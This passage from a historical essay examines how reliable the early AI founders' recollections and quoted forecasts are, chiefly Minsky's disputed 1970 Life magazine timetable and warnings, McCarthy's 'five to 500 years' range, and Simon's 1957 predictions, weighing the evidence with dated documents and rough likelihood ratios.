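The error probably runs in the same direction for the founders. A founder interviewed in 1989 or 1997 knew that thirty or forty years of work had not produced a human-level machine, and this knowledge would have biased his memory towards caution. Markus's result suggests the same bias, because by then the founders' opinions were more cautious than many of their early ones. A former student of theirs interviewed today, when machines do so much intellectual work, might make the opposite error and remember having expected this.

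The size of the error Fischhoff and Beyth found in students' memories of their own predictions can't be applied to the founders. Fischhoff and Beyth waited months to ask, while Minsky's interviewer was asking about 1970, decades earlier. The students had given percentages on a form, about events that meant little to them, and had no reason to think about their answers again. Founders had published their forecasts, and critics had quoted them back for decades. That repetition should help founders remember the wording, but it also gives them practice at explaining it away.

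Neisser's result is perhaps the most useful of the three for interpreting interviews. If Minsky and McCarthy often told people that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come, either might sincerely remember saying so in a particular year when he actually said it later. McCarthy's false memory of the 1948 symposium looks like this kind of mistake. He got his own idea of intelligent computers from the meeting and later remembered it as the speakers' topic.

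People also misremember simple dates. A Stanford draft in McCarthy's files, *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* (1973), dates the coining of "artificial intelligence" to 1954, although McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the phrase in their 1955 proposal. David Stork later wrote that he had spent time with Minsky "around 1999" while editing the book in which Minsky recalled his old opinions, but that book was published in 1997. An error of a year or two in a reminiscence is therefore unremarkable, and an argument that depends on whether someone changed his mind in 1969 or 1971 needs documents from the time.

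Hindsight can mislead readers too. *AI prediction case study 1*, which examines the forecasts made at Dartmouth, warns that people often feel that past events were inevitable and that those present should have realised it. A reader who feels this way will find the optimism of 1961 foolish, and may be too quick to think a founder who later denied it was covering up.

### Minsky in 1961, 1967 and 1997

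In *HAL's Legacy*, a book Stork edited about the computer in the film *2001*, Minsky denied the timetable that *Life* had attributed to him in 1970. He said he had instead "believed in realism", and summed up his view with McCarthy's remark that, with really hard work, an intelligent system would arrive in four to four hundred years.

Muehlhauser reprints two earlier statements by Minsky. In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said he was very optimistic about machines that solve intellectual problems and added, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He thought that Simon and his colleagues agreed. In 1967, near the start of a textbook on the theory of computation, he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would still be beyond machines, and that he was "convinced" researchers would by then have substantially solved the problem of AI.

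These statements don't necessarily refute the recollection, because a person can give a very wide range and still have a hopeful guess inside it. How hopeful the guess is depends on how he spreads his belief over the range. For a range of four to 400 years, he could treat every year as equally likely, or he could treat every doubling of the waiting time as equally likely, so that four to eight years gets the same chance as 200 to 400. The second is probably closer to what someone means by a range like this.

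| How belief is spread over 4 to 400 years | Chance of success within 30 years | Chance of success within 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equally likely | 7% | 10% |
| Every doubling equally likely | 44% | 53% |

For the second row, the chance of success within *t* years is

log(*t* ÷ 4) ÷ log(400 ÷ 4)

which for 30 years is log 7.5 ÷ log 100, or 0.44.

At 33, Minsky could expect to live for about another 45 years. If he had held the four-to-400-year view in 1961 and spread it in the second way, he would have thought his odds of living to see such a machine were slightly better than even. "Within our lifetime machines *may* surpass us" reasonably expresses those odds, so the 1961 statement doesn't contradict the recollection.

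The 1967 statement is much harder to square with it. Even on the more generous spread, the chance within a generation of thirty years is only 44%, and nobody should be convinced of something he thinks probably won't happen. Minsky may have thought that machines would master most "compartments of intellect" soon while a complete intelligent system might still take centuries, although his words about substantially solving the whole problem make that unlikely. Or he may have changed his mind between 1967 and 1970. Some researchers did become less optimistic in those years, but the material here includes no document by Minsky from 1968 or 1969 showing that he did.

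The comparison shows that Minsky did not consistently express his "realism" in print in the years before 1970. In 1967 he published a confident forecast of what would happen within a generation, and he left it out when he described his views in the 1997 interview. Counted as thirty years, that generation ended in 1997. The comparison doesn't show that he was lying, and it can't show what he believed in 1970.

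### How far back the wide range goes

Minsky could have heard McCarthy's range by 1970 if McCarthy was already giving it, but the earliest instance Muehlhauser found is from 1977. That year McCarthy told a journalist that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He also gave his range of five to 500 years. The earliest sign of Minsky using the range is a 1981 article, where he wrote that McCarthy had told a reporter "four to 400 years".

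McCarthy was still giving the same answer a quarter of a century later. In his lecture slides, he asked when human-level AI would come and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" (McCarthy, 2004).

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | McCarthy | AI will take five to 500 years |
| 1978 | McCarthy | Domestic robots are five to 500 years away |
| 1981 | Minsky, citing McCarthy | Four to 400 years |
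| 1997 | Minsky, on his views around 1970 | Four to four hundred years |
| 2004 | McCarthy | Maybe five years, maybe 500 |

McCarthy says "five" in every version of the joke that comes directly from him. The versions with "four" come from Minsky and from McCorduck's memoir. McCarthy may sometimes have said "four," or his friends may have misremembered the joke and kept repeating their own version. Either way, a later book that has "four to four hundred" probably got it from Minsky or McCorduck, not from McCarthy's own statements.

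The range is the same in the first and last rows, which are twenty-seven years apart. Read literally, the 1977 answer allows an intelligent machine as early as 1982, and the 2004 answer allows one as early as 2009. McCarthy meant that the missing ideas might come to somebody next week or to nobody for centuries, and he evidently wasn't tracking a target date. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what he or Minsky expected at any given moment, because a person could keep repeating it through periods of great optimism and pessimism.

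By 1997 Minsky had been repeating the line for at least sixteen years. A person might assign such a familiar phrase to the wrong year, as Dean did with Nixon's praise. The 1977 article shows only that the line existed by then. McCarthy could have been saying it in conversation since 1965, which a newspaper search would not reveal.

### What McCarthy's own files add

The Stanford laboratory's computer tapes are a better place to look than newspapers. In 1998 McCarthy and a few veterans of the laboratory started the Saildart Archive to preserve the tapes' contents. According to McCarthy's 1990 letter about copying the tapes, the files go back to 1969, just early enough to cover the period Minsky was recalling.

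One file does provide earlier evidence of the idea, though it doesn't contain the phrase. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum of two or three pages, was saved on 11 May 1973. It is unsigned, but it is in a directory marked with McCarthy's initials, and its writer refers to "my papers of 1959, 1963, and 1968". He wrote it for a meeting about ARPA's support for AI. He told the meeting that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a programme with a substantial probability of producing high intelligence "in a specific time". He compared the difficulty to that of designing an artificial animal in DNA that would have specified properties and breed true.

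Here McCarthy expresses his later "realism" in his own words, with no reporter involved, four years before the earliest newspaper version. The statement is more credible as evidence of what he thought because it was awkward to make at a meeting about funding, where an agency would presumably have preferred a schedule. However, it comes two and a half years after the *Life* article, and it is evidence only of McCarthy's views. It doesn't show how much of this Minsky agreed with.

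In the same memorandum, McCarthy called progress in the theory of AI "disappointingly slow", which suggests that he had hoped for faster progress and may not always have been cautious. He blamed the slow progress on wrong ideas about method, which he said had kept people from working on the right problems.

In the early 1970s, McCarthy thought that machines would ultimately do any intellectual task people could, but faster and more reliably, and that the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years. He also discussed controlling artificial intelligence, which the oral historians never asked him about. He thought people would be able to keep it from getting out of hand if they wanted to, but that there was little anyone could or should do about it yet, because the methods would have to rest on a better understanding of intelligence. The main danger he saw was its successful use by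 "the bad guys" in some conflict. These statements are better evidence of his opinion at the time than the interviews of 1989 and 2007, which are useful as supplements.

A file date records when somebody saved a text, so that version may have been written earlier. The archive also holds the memorandum as *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), with the same opening but a date two years later. Anyone who found only that copy would wrongly conclude that McCarthy first reached this opinion in April 1975.

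McCarthy's attack on the Lighthill report has the same problem, but worse. Sir James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, had reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 and found most of it disappointing. The online copy of McCarthy's reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, is dated June 2000 at the bottom, but it refers to 1978 as a future year. The reply was written in the 1970s, and somebody converted it for the web much later.

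In the review McCarthy complained about colleagues who invented general schemes for intelligent behaviour and then published predictions of what computers would achieve by a certain time. He named two such schemes, GPS (the General Problem Solver of Newell, Shaw and Simon) and PLANNER (a programming language from MIT). He wrote that it would be "a great relief" to everyone else if such inventors were more guarded. He also refused to set a date by which failure to reach master-level chess should count as a disappointment for the whole field.

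Yet McCarthy had himself bet on chess. Lighthill had observed that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs, and McCarthy replied that if they could do no better by 1978, he would lose a bet of £250. He would be disappointed, "though not extremely surprised". He had made the bet in 1968 with the chess master David Levy, who won. McCarthy thus gave a wide range and an optimistic guess almost in the same paragraph. He thought the programs were likely enough to succeed by 1978 to risk £250, but he also thought that nobody could say when they must succeed.

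McCarthy (1978), *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of an encyclopedia article, uses plainer language than the newspapers of the time. McCarthy wrote that until somebody makes a breakthrough in giving programs a general view of the world, human-level intelligence is "far off" except in narrow domains. He did not say how far off the breakthrough was, so "far off" sounds like a forecast of many decades only when it is read without that condition.

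### Was the Stanford laboratory a ten-year project?

However, Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started work at Stanford in 1963, he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called a "then-plausible" goal. If Moravec was right, McCarthy acquired his realism between 1963 and 1973.

Moravec was a schoolboy in 1963 and arrived at Stanford as a graduate student in the early 1970s, so at best he was repeating what he had heard in the laboratory. He might easily have rounded a vaguer story to ten years, since he was fond of ten-year forecasts himself. His 1977 essay *Intelligent Machines* calculated that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems and argued that the gap could close in ten years. But he worked in McCarthy's laboratory for years and had many chances to hear the story from McCarthy himself.

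McCarthy described the laboratory's founding differently in his 2007 Computer History Museum interview. He said he got a fairly moderate grant from Licklider for work on AI, began to think about what computer vision would need, decided that a robot must be able to locate an object and represent its shape, and then applied for a much larger contract. He did not mention a ten-year plan. But Nilsson had asked him how the laboratory started, not what he had hoped for, and after forty-four years he could easily have left out a grand goal that failed.

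The 1973 draft on AI and the Defense Department gives a little support to both men. It describes the field's original long-term goal as machines as intelligent as humans, and distinguishes this from the short-term goals, which were specific tasks. So there is good evidence from within ten years of the laboratory's founding for the goal in Moravec's claim, but not for the decade in which it was supposed to be reached.

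Late in life, McCarthy admitted to his early optimism. Nilsson reported that at a 2006 conference McCarthy gave the main reason the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations: "AI is harder than we thought." In the 2007 interview, he told Nilsson he had believed that a lot of clever people could make substantial progress in one summer, and that this was "very much over optimistic". Hindsight bias would have led him to remember expecting trouble all along, so these admissions deserve more trust than a recollection of caution would. The printed proposal of 1955 also confirms them.

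McCarthy admitted that he had expected too much of the summer of 1956, but it doesn't follow that in 1963 he expected a fully intelligent machine by 1973. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's earliest expectations were similar to Simon's and Minsky's. That guess seems reasonable, since McCarthy recalled planning a robot that would assemble an electronics kit within a couple of years.

Even if Moravec was right, McCarthy needn't have contradicted himself, because a goal isn't a forecast. Someone who spread his belief over five to 500 years in the second of the two ways above would give success within ten years a 15% chance, which might well justify aiming for it, given how valuable success would be. A funding proposal from 1963 would settle the matter, but the tapes start six years later.

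### Simon, whose forecast came with a deadline

Simon's forecasts are the easiest to check because he made four ten-year predictions in November 1957 and then published them, so nobody has to rely on his memory for the wording. The deadline was November 1967. McCarthy's encyclopedia draft records that in that year an MIT chess program won the class D trophy at a tournament, a prize for modest amateurs. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota open and got a Master's rating. Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match in 1997, so the chess prediction took 40 years instead of ten.

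McCarthy attributed the slow progress to chess masters who wrote programs without noticing much of what they did when they analysed a position. One master had his program examine 2,401 final positions, not noticing that it could skip most of them because a single good reply is enough to reject a move. If people miss this much of their own thinking as it happens, there is little reason to expect them to describe it perfectly twenty years later.

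Simon gave his later account of the predictions to McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*, long after the deadline had passed. It is retrospective evidence about his reasons, such as why he chose ten years or what he hoped the audience would take away. It doesn't change how confident the predictions were in print, and a claim that he had only meant to be provocative would need support from a letter or draft from 1957.

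McCarthy gave an independent explanation of the forecasts, closer in time and much less friendly. He complained about published predictions tied to GPS, and though he named no one, he must have meant Simon and Newell. He thought their time scales followed from their belief that any problem-solving ability would fit into their scheme. His account is useful because he had no need to defend the forecasts, although he did have a rival approach to promote.

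The chess prediction is unusually hard to reinterpret later, since everyone knows what a world champion is. The prediction that psychological theories would become programs or qualitative statements is much easier to reinterpret. McCarthy wrote in 1978 that the approach to psychology Newell and Simon had started had mainly replaced behaviourism, the older school that dealt only in stimuli and responses. Simon could therefore have honestly remembered this prediction as a success, though a critic could fairly have called it a failure because not many psychologists were writing programs. Vaguer forecasts are easier to reinterpret in memory, and the founders' statements about machines as intelligent as people were vaguer than any of Simon's four predictions.

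Herbert Simon's broadest statement in the 1957 lecture, about "a visible future", had no deadline, so he could have looked back on it at any age without having to admit a mistake. His better-known 1960 prediction, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, is separate and was made in a different context.

Simon's memory of 1956 was shaky in other ways. He couldn't confirm Feigenbaum's story about the thinking machine, and he conceded to McCorduck about Dartmouth after they looked at Minsky's old paper together. Neither matter was a forecast, but both suggest that even a brilliant and confident person may not remember accurately.

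### Testing a recollection

1. Write down what the person claims to have thought, about what, and when. Minsky's claim concerns an "intelligent system" and his opinion around 1970. If the date is vague, allow a couple of years on either side.

2. Work out which way hindsight would pull. Look at what had happened by the time of the interview, and at what the speaker believed by then. Discount a recollection that goes with the pull and give extra credit to one that goes against it, such as McCarthy's admission about Dartmouth.

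3. Find the nearest dated statement by the same person on each side of the recalled date. For Minsky the printed ones are from 1967 and 1981, which leaves fourteen years in which he could have changed his mind. A friend's document can show that an opinion was in circulation, but it can't fill that gap.

4. Date the documents properly. Look for events the writer mentions as past or future, and treat a computer's file date as the latest possible date for the text. Even this can mislead slightly. McCarthy's encyclopedia draft has a file date of 2 April 1978 and describes a textbook as the most popular "as of the middle of 1978", presumably because he was writing for readers who would see it later.

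5. Make sure that the recollection and the document are the same kind of statement. A goal, a bet, a hope and a forecast can all differ in one person on one day. So can a forecast about chess and a forecast about intelligence in general.

6. Try honestly to make both true before calling either false. If one of them is a range, put rough probabilities on it, as in the table for Minsky, and see whether the other statement would still be a natural thing to say.

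7. If the recollection contains a memorable phrase, search for its first appearance, and search for the idea in other words too. Muehlhauser's search for the range stopped at 1977, while the thought behind it was on a Stanford tape from 1973.

8. Keep the old statement and the later comment apart when writing up the result. McCarthy showed how to do it with a paper on home computer terminals that he had given at a conference in Bordeaux in 1970. McCarthy (2000) reissued it with new footnotes that compared his proposals with how things had turned out, and claimed "quite a few prophet points". Readers can decide for themselves whether he earned them, because what he wrote in 1970 is still there above the notes.

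## The disputed Minsky quotations in Life magazine, 1970

On 20 November 1970 the American picture magazine *Life* ran an article about a robot in California. The article quotes Marvin Minsky as promising a machine as intelligent as an average person within eight years, and as warning that people who lose control to computers may never get it back. Minsky denied making the promise.

The warnings matter more than the promise for anyone studying the founders' attitudes. McCorduck thought that none of the four chief founders had shared the later fears about superhuman machines. If the *Life* quotations are genuine, she was wrong about Minsky, at least about his views in 1970.

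### What Darrach attributed to Minsky

The reporter Brad Darrach wrote *Shaky, the first electronic person* about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory in Menlo Park. Darrach reported that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself at fantastic speed, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. On that timetable, a human-level machine would arrive between late 1973 and late 1978, and a superhuman one about a year later.

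Darrach's Minsky also has a lot to say about control:

- People's limited minds may not be able to control such immense mentalities.
- Computers that design better computers could start a spiral that gets out of control.
- Nobody could simply unplug a computer that defended a country or ran its economy. That would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and the Russians were only about three years behind.
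- He had warned the Pentagon "again and again" that the field was getting into very dangerous country, and the people there didn't seem to understand.

The remark about pets comes at the end of this discussion. Darrach has Minsky say that once the computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' sufferance. The quotation ends, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The words "says Minsky" appear two sentences earlier in the same quotation, so Darrach clearly attributed the remark to him.

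*Life* printed the pets sentence again as a large heading, without naming the speaker. Another heading, "There need be no question of computer malice", ends with a quotation mark as if somebody had said it, but in the article the sentence is Darrach's narration. A reader who copied that heading would credit an interviewee with the reporter's words.

Two claims about the forecast need separate treatment: that Minsky said these words, or something very close to them, to Darrach, and that in 1970 he believed roughly what they say, that a human-level machine would probably exist by about 1980. He could have said it to tease a reporter without believing it, or believed it without ever telling Darrach.

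### The denials

McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that AI researchers felt Darrach had victimised them with "outright lies". She said Minsky was so angry that he wrote a long rebuttal and denied quotations in the article. Daniel Crevier similarly wrote in his 1993 history *AI* that Minsky vehemently denied the three-to-eight-year statement when he saw it in print, and issued a letter denouncing the article. Muehlhauser, who quotes both historians, was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. He also quotes an interview in Stork's *HAL's Legacy* in which Minsky called the quotation "made up".

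McCorduck refers to "quotations" in general, and Crevier refers only to the timetable. Neither passage indicates whether Minsky also disowned the warnings or the remark about pets, and neither suggests that he denied talking to Darrach.

Minsky's denial is open to doubt because the forecast failed badly, which gave him an obvious motive to disown it. By 1993 he was evidently touchy about such things, since colleagues warned Horgan before his visit that Minsky was defensive about AI's falling fortunes. But if Crevier is right that Minsky objected as soon as he saw the article, he wasn't trying to escape a failed forecast, because even its earliest date was still three years away.

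Minsky may have had other reasons to deny it, though. His colleagues would read that he had promised something many of them thought wishful. The article also has him complain that the Pentagon, which was paying for most AI research, didn't understand the danger. As a laboratory director, he might well have wanted to take back that remark even if he had made it.

Suppose there was a 30% chance that Minsky would deny the forecast if he had said it, and a 90% chance if he hadn't. His denial then has a likelihood ratio of one third for the claim that he said these words. People often complain of being misquoted, and some of them are wrong, so the denial is only moderate evidence against the quotation. It is weaker evidence about whether he held the view, with a ratio of perhaps 0.6, because he could have shared the opinion and still objected to words he hadn't said.

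The 1997 comment adds little to this, because someone who has already denounced a quotation will keep denouncing it whether or not he said it. Minsky's accompanying memory that he had always been a realist about timing is consistent with hindsight bias. So is his late story about advising the film director Stanley Kubrick, in which he recalled doubting that the computers of 2001 would understand much of what they said.

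The two historians may not be independent witnesses either. Crevier wrote fourteen years after McCorduck and could have learned of the rebuttal from her book. Both could also have heard about it from Minsky, in which case all the evidence for his early denial comes from him.

### What Raphael said, and what the robot could do

The most damaging testimony comes from Bertram Raphael, one of the three men Darrach named as heads of the Shakey project. He told McCorduck that the team had been "completely taken in" by Darrach's sincerity. According to Raphael, the team was changing from one computer system to another the whole time Darrach was there and never demonstrated anything for him, yet Darrach wrote as if he had watched the robot hurry from office to office. Raphael also said that many direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

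In the article, Darrach stands beside the robot Shakey while a scientist types an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks into three rooms, and finds the platform in the fourth. It pushes a ramp against the platform, detects a gap, closes it, drives up, and pushes the block off. Darrach gets gooseflesh when he realises that he and the robot are thinking the same thing.

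Other evidence supports Raphael. Peter Hart, who worked on the project, writes in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) that the team replaced its first computer with a more powerful one in 1970 and began rewriting most of the software at about that time. Darrach doesn't date his visit, but he mentions work that Minsky had started "this fall", so he was still writing in the autumn of 1970. He gives Minsky's age as 42, but Minsky had turned 43 in August, so either the two talked before then or Darrach got this wrong too.

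The stated speed of four miles an hour is also wrong. In the same 2017 article, Edward Feigenbaum remembers Shakey computing slowly and laboriously as it crossed one large room. He guesses that it travelled less than a kilometre in total, a distance it would have covered in just over nine minutes at four miles an hour.

But the experiment Darrach described was real. *1967*, an illustrated history of the robot on the website Cyberneticzoo, has photographs of Shakey at the ramp and platform dated 7 October 1969, more than a year before the article. He was also right that the robot steered by the baseboards. Hart explains that the team used dark ones so that Shakey could correct errors in its position. It looks as though someone at SRI described the test to Darrach, or showed him pictures or a film of it, and he wrote it up as something he had seen, with the robot moving at several times its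 real speed.

If Darrach treated Minsky the same way, the quotation came from a real conversation that Darrach made more dramatic. Minsky might have said that it could take three to eight years with enough money and good luck, or he might have been describing what would happen after some breakthrough. This is a guess, but it fits both the article and Raphael's phrase "out of context", which implies that Minsky did say the quoted words.

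Raphael's account is strong evidence that Darrach was unreliable, but Raphael worked in California and didn't witness what Minsky said at MIT. A reasonable estimate is that a complaint like his had a 20% chance of arising if the Minsky quotation was genuine and a 50% chance if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Raphael had SRI's reputation to protect, but his version includes the slightly embarrassing fact that the robot wasn't working when a national magazine visited.

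His former colleagues were gentler. In 2017 Hart wrote only that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit", and Nils Nilsson, the third head of the project, wrote about Shakey in the same article without accusing Darrach of anything. But they were celebrating the robot's fiftieth anniversary and had no particular reason to reopen an old quarrel.

### The errors

Muehlhauser lists three mistakes as reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Darrach spells the robot's name "Shaky", calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says Shakey could explore the moon for months without a signal from earth. Crevier commented on the last claim that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

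The first two show that neither Darrach nor *Life* checked simple facts. They are weak evidence about whether Darrach could write down a sentence correctly. Someone who had only heard the robot's name might easily spell it like the adjective.

The claim about the moon is more interesting, because SRI had encouraged such ideas. In its December 1965 proposal to the military, SRI promised automata that would gather information "in a hostile environment" and gave 1970 to 1980 as the period involved. A photograph caption in *1967* reports that scientists at the institute thought machines like Shakey could someday explore Mars. Darrach wrote that Shakey itself could do the job on the moon if it had "the right devices" and basic instructions. He took a distant hope from the people he interviewed and presented it as almost possible already. He could have shortened Minsky's timetable in the same way.

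If a reader already accepts Raphael's account, the errors add little, because they are just more evidence that the reporter was careless. A ratio of about 0.8 for the words seems enough.

Later complaints about Darrach's work are even weaker evidence. Chess for All Ages (2022) quotes a 2018 post that accuses him of relying on hearsay and embellishing it when he wrote about the chess champion Bobby Fischer. The accusation resembles Raphael's, but it comes from a Fischer supporter, concerns a different subject and adds no evidence about the 1970 quotations.

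### What speaks for the quotation

Minsky wrote in 1961 that he expected great things within his lifetime, and in 1967 that he expected them within a generation. Someone who publishes such optimistic forecasts is more likely than a cautious colleague to say something wild to a reporter, so they support the claim that he said the words Life quoted, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5.

They give much less support to the claim that he held this view. If Minsky thought in 1970 that a human-level machine was three to eight years away, he should have thought in 1967 that it was six to eleven years away, unless something in between had led him to expect it sooner. "Within a generation," the phrase in his 1967 textbook, is an odd way to say that. He may have been leaving himself room for error in a textbook, but the phrase fits an expected wait of twenty or thirty years at least as well.

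Some of the ideas in the quotation sound like Minsky's. The self-educating machine in *Life* resembles the one he described to WGBH in about 1990. Darrach also quotes him as calling the brain a computer "that happens to be made out of meat", and *Machinery of the Mind* mentions that he once referred to the brain as a "meat machine". That mention could come from a separate memory of a favourite phrase or from a loose recollection of the *Life* article.

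Darrach reports that he checked the prophecy with other AI researchers. Many of them called Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. This counts slightly in Darrach's favour, because a reporter inventing a sensational forecast had no need to invent people who doubted it. He also says the prophecy left him smiling nervously at his own credulity, as if he had fallen for a clever piece of science fiction.

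But the fifteen-year figure also comes from Darrach, who names nobody who gave it, so it can't confirm his honesty without assuming it. His claim that "all agreed" there would be such a machine isn't a fair picture of the profession either. Most of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected to wait more than twenty years. He may have talked mostly to optimists or remembered the most quotable answers.

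The article itself gives a reason to doubt that Minsky believed the lower end of his range. It describes machines as "still in nursery school" when it came to ordinary language. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary, who had a little lamb, didn't have it for lunch. If all went well, they would finish in late 1972, a year before the earliest date in Minsky's range for a machine that could read Shakespeare and play office politics.

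### Did he say it, and did he believe it?

A reader who knew only the article might give an 80% chance that Minsky said roughly these words, because press quotations usually get the gist right, but a lower chance, say 50%, that he held the view, given the nursery rhymes and his fondness for provoking people. The table multiplies these starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The numbers are judgments, and the 1997 denial and the factual errors are given smaller effects because they overlap with the evidence above them.

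| Evidence | He said these words | He held this view |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, from the article alone | 80% | 50% |
| Denial reported soon after publication | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| "Made up", 1997 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Raphael on invented scenes and quotations | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Factual errors | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Printed forecasts of 1961 and 1967 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Colleagues' "15 years" | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Final probability | 41% | 25% |

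The first result is close to 50% and depends heavily on Raphael's complaint. If the complaint is only weak evidence about a conversation Raphael didn't attend, so that its ratio is 0.7 instead of 0.4, the probability that Minsky said the words rises to 54%. The evidence is too uncertain to state as fact either that Minsky said them or that Darrach made them up.

The second result is more robust, because it starts lower and hardly anything raises it. It is also the one that matters for judging what Minsky thought. The looser claim, that he expected human-level machines within a few decades, doesn't depend on *Life*, because he made it in his own words in his 1967 textbook and, as far as these accounts show, never disowned it.

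The warnings are harder to assess because the surviving accounts of the denial don't mention them specifically. Darrach had a motive to exaggerate them, since the article's subtitle advertised "the fascinating and fearsome reality" of a machine with a mind of its own. They also fit poorly with what Minsky told Horgan in 1993, when he said that people should create beings smarter than themselves and showed no sign of dread.

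Still, the argument about the off switch is quite specific. It is that a country that had come to rely on a machine would be unable to turn it off even if the switch worked, and that a military rival would benefit. Darrach could have thought of that himself, but it sounds more like something a technical person told him. According to the article, Minsky and Papert both believed that people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of vital systems. Minsky could easily have held that moderate position while also wishing for smarter successors. If he did warn the Pentagon repeatedly, some of the warnings may survive in letters to the office that funded him, and even one dated letter would be better evidence than the whole *Life* article.

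### The "pets" remark after 1970

The joke about pets has had a more confusing career than the forecast, because people disagree about who made it and what it meant.

McCorduck's 2019 memoir credits a similar remark to Fredkin, who was then at MIT, and dates it to more than forty years earlier. The passage mentions neither *Life* nor Minsky. *Marvin Minsky*, a copy of a Wikiquote page, credits the remark to Minsky in Darrach's words and gives the date and page number, 68, but has no note beside it about Minsky's complaints.

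American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has a third version. It quotes Minsky's 1967 forecast and then reports that he "was cocky enough to add" that within ten years computers wouldn't even keep people as pets. It gives no source.

| Where it appears | Speaker | When he said it | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Life*, 1970 | Minsky | 1970 | After people lose control, becoming pets would be good luck |
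| McCorduck's memoir, 2019 | Fredkin | Before 1979 | Clever machines would find people dull |
| *Marvin Minsky*, the Wikiquote copy | Minsky | 20 November 1970 | As in *Life* |
| American Heritage | Minsky | About 1967 | Machines will soon have no use for people |

The attribution to Minsky dates from 1970, forty-nine years before the memoir. But McCorduck knew both men and had recorded them, so she is a better witness than most to who said what, though she could still have mixed up two friends' jokes after four decades. The transcript of her interview with Fredkin is the obvious place to check.

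Both attributions may be right. Minsky and Fredkin moved in the same circle at MIT, where a good joke about robots would have spread quickly. Fredkin might have got it from Minsky or from *Life*. Or he might have invented it, and Darrach might have heard it at MIT and attributed it to the better-known Minsky. Raphael's complaint about imaginary quotations makes this last possibility more plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. It is safe to say only that *Life* attributed the remark to Minsky in 1970 and that McCorduck later attributed a similar one to Fredkin.

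The American Heritage version is probably a distortion. It places the remark next to a sentence from a textbook published three years earlier and adds a ten-year deadline, which may come from the "three to eight" years in *Life*. It also reverses the meaning. In *Life* the machines might keep people as pets, if people are lucky, while in this version they won't bother. The changes make Minsky seem to be boasting about progress rather than worrying about control. He could have said something like this on another occasion, but a writer would need to find that occasion before using the quotation.

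### Where the rebuttal might be

Minsky's rebuttal would settle more than further argument about Darrach's character. If it dates from the winter of 1970, it shows what he was willing to say about timing before the forecast could fail. It might include the timetable he thought he had given, and it would show which quotations he objected to. If he disputed the forecast of three to eight years but not the warnings, the warnings would be far more credible, because he was angry enough that he would probably have gone through the article line by line.

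An objection from Minsky could have appeared in *Life* itself in the following weeks, perhaps heavily cut, since the issue's contents page lists a regular department for letters to the editors (Time Inc., 1970). A long rebuttal is more likely to have reached colleagues directly, so the newsletters that AI researchers circulated in 1970 and 1971 are worth reading, as are Minsky's own papers and the Stanford computer files.

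McCorduck's collection at Carnegie Mellon may be the best place to look for the rebuttal. She knew it was long, so she had probably seen it or talked to somebody who had. Her files might also contain the rest of what Raphael told her. Darrach's notes, if *Life* kept them, would be better evidence of what Minsky said than anything Minsky wrote afterwards.

### The quotation today

Readers in 2026 can easily find the forecast without learning that anyone disputes it. *This week in The History of AI*, an undated post on the AIWS website, repeats it in the title, with the accurate statement that Minsky "was quoted in Life magazine". The post also calls the robot "Shakey the Dog", an error that isn't in Darrach's article. Some online retellings add that the journalist asked when computers would be as intelligent as people and that Minsky answered without hesitating. Darrach printed no question,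 so nobody knows whether Minsky was answering one, or what conditions it contained.

Dates on web pages can mislead anyone measuring how often people still use these quotations. The American Heritage article is dated August 2026, but it treats Microsoft's animated Office Assistant as a current product, so it must be a couple of decades old.

The case against the quotation is just as easy to find. Muehlhauser's study, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, is on the website of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A scan of the magazine is still the better source for Darrach's exact words, because later transcriptions contain errors. In Muehlhauser's study, the machine will "be able to" educate itself, where *Life* has "begin to". The transcription in *1967* has "men know it is difficult" to monitor large computers, where Darrach wrote "even now it is difficult".

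The article's forecast appeals to writers who think that AI researchers always promise too much, and its warnings appeal to those who think that researchers saw the danger from the beginning. Both the forecast and the warnings depend on Darrach's reporting, so a writer who rejects the timetable because he was unreliable needs a separate reason to trust the warnings, such as a letter to the Pentagon. A writer who quotes the timetable as fact should be prepared to explain why Minsky was begging the generals to be careful.

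## Quotations that have lost their date, context or speaker

Nobody has shown whether Minsky said the things *Life* printed. The original words of many other famous quotations from the founders survive, but people repeating them have cut off half a sentence, strengthened a claim or attached the wrong year. These errors are easier to correct because the original is often in print.

Historians call the path of a quotation, from its first appearance to the version in hand, its provenance. Tracing it takes five steps.

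1. Find the earliest appearance. Search for a few unusual words rather than the whole sentence, because small words change in copying. If a book gives a source, go to that source, and then to whatever that source cites.

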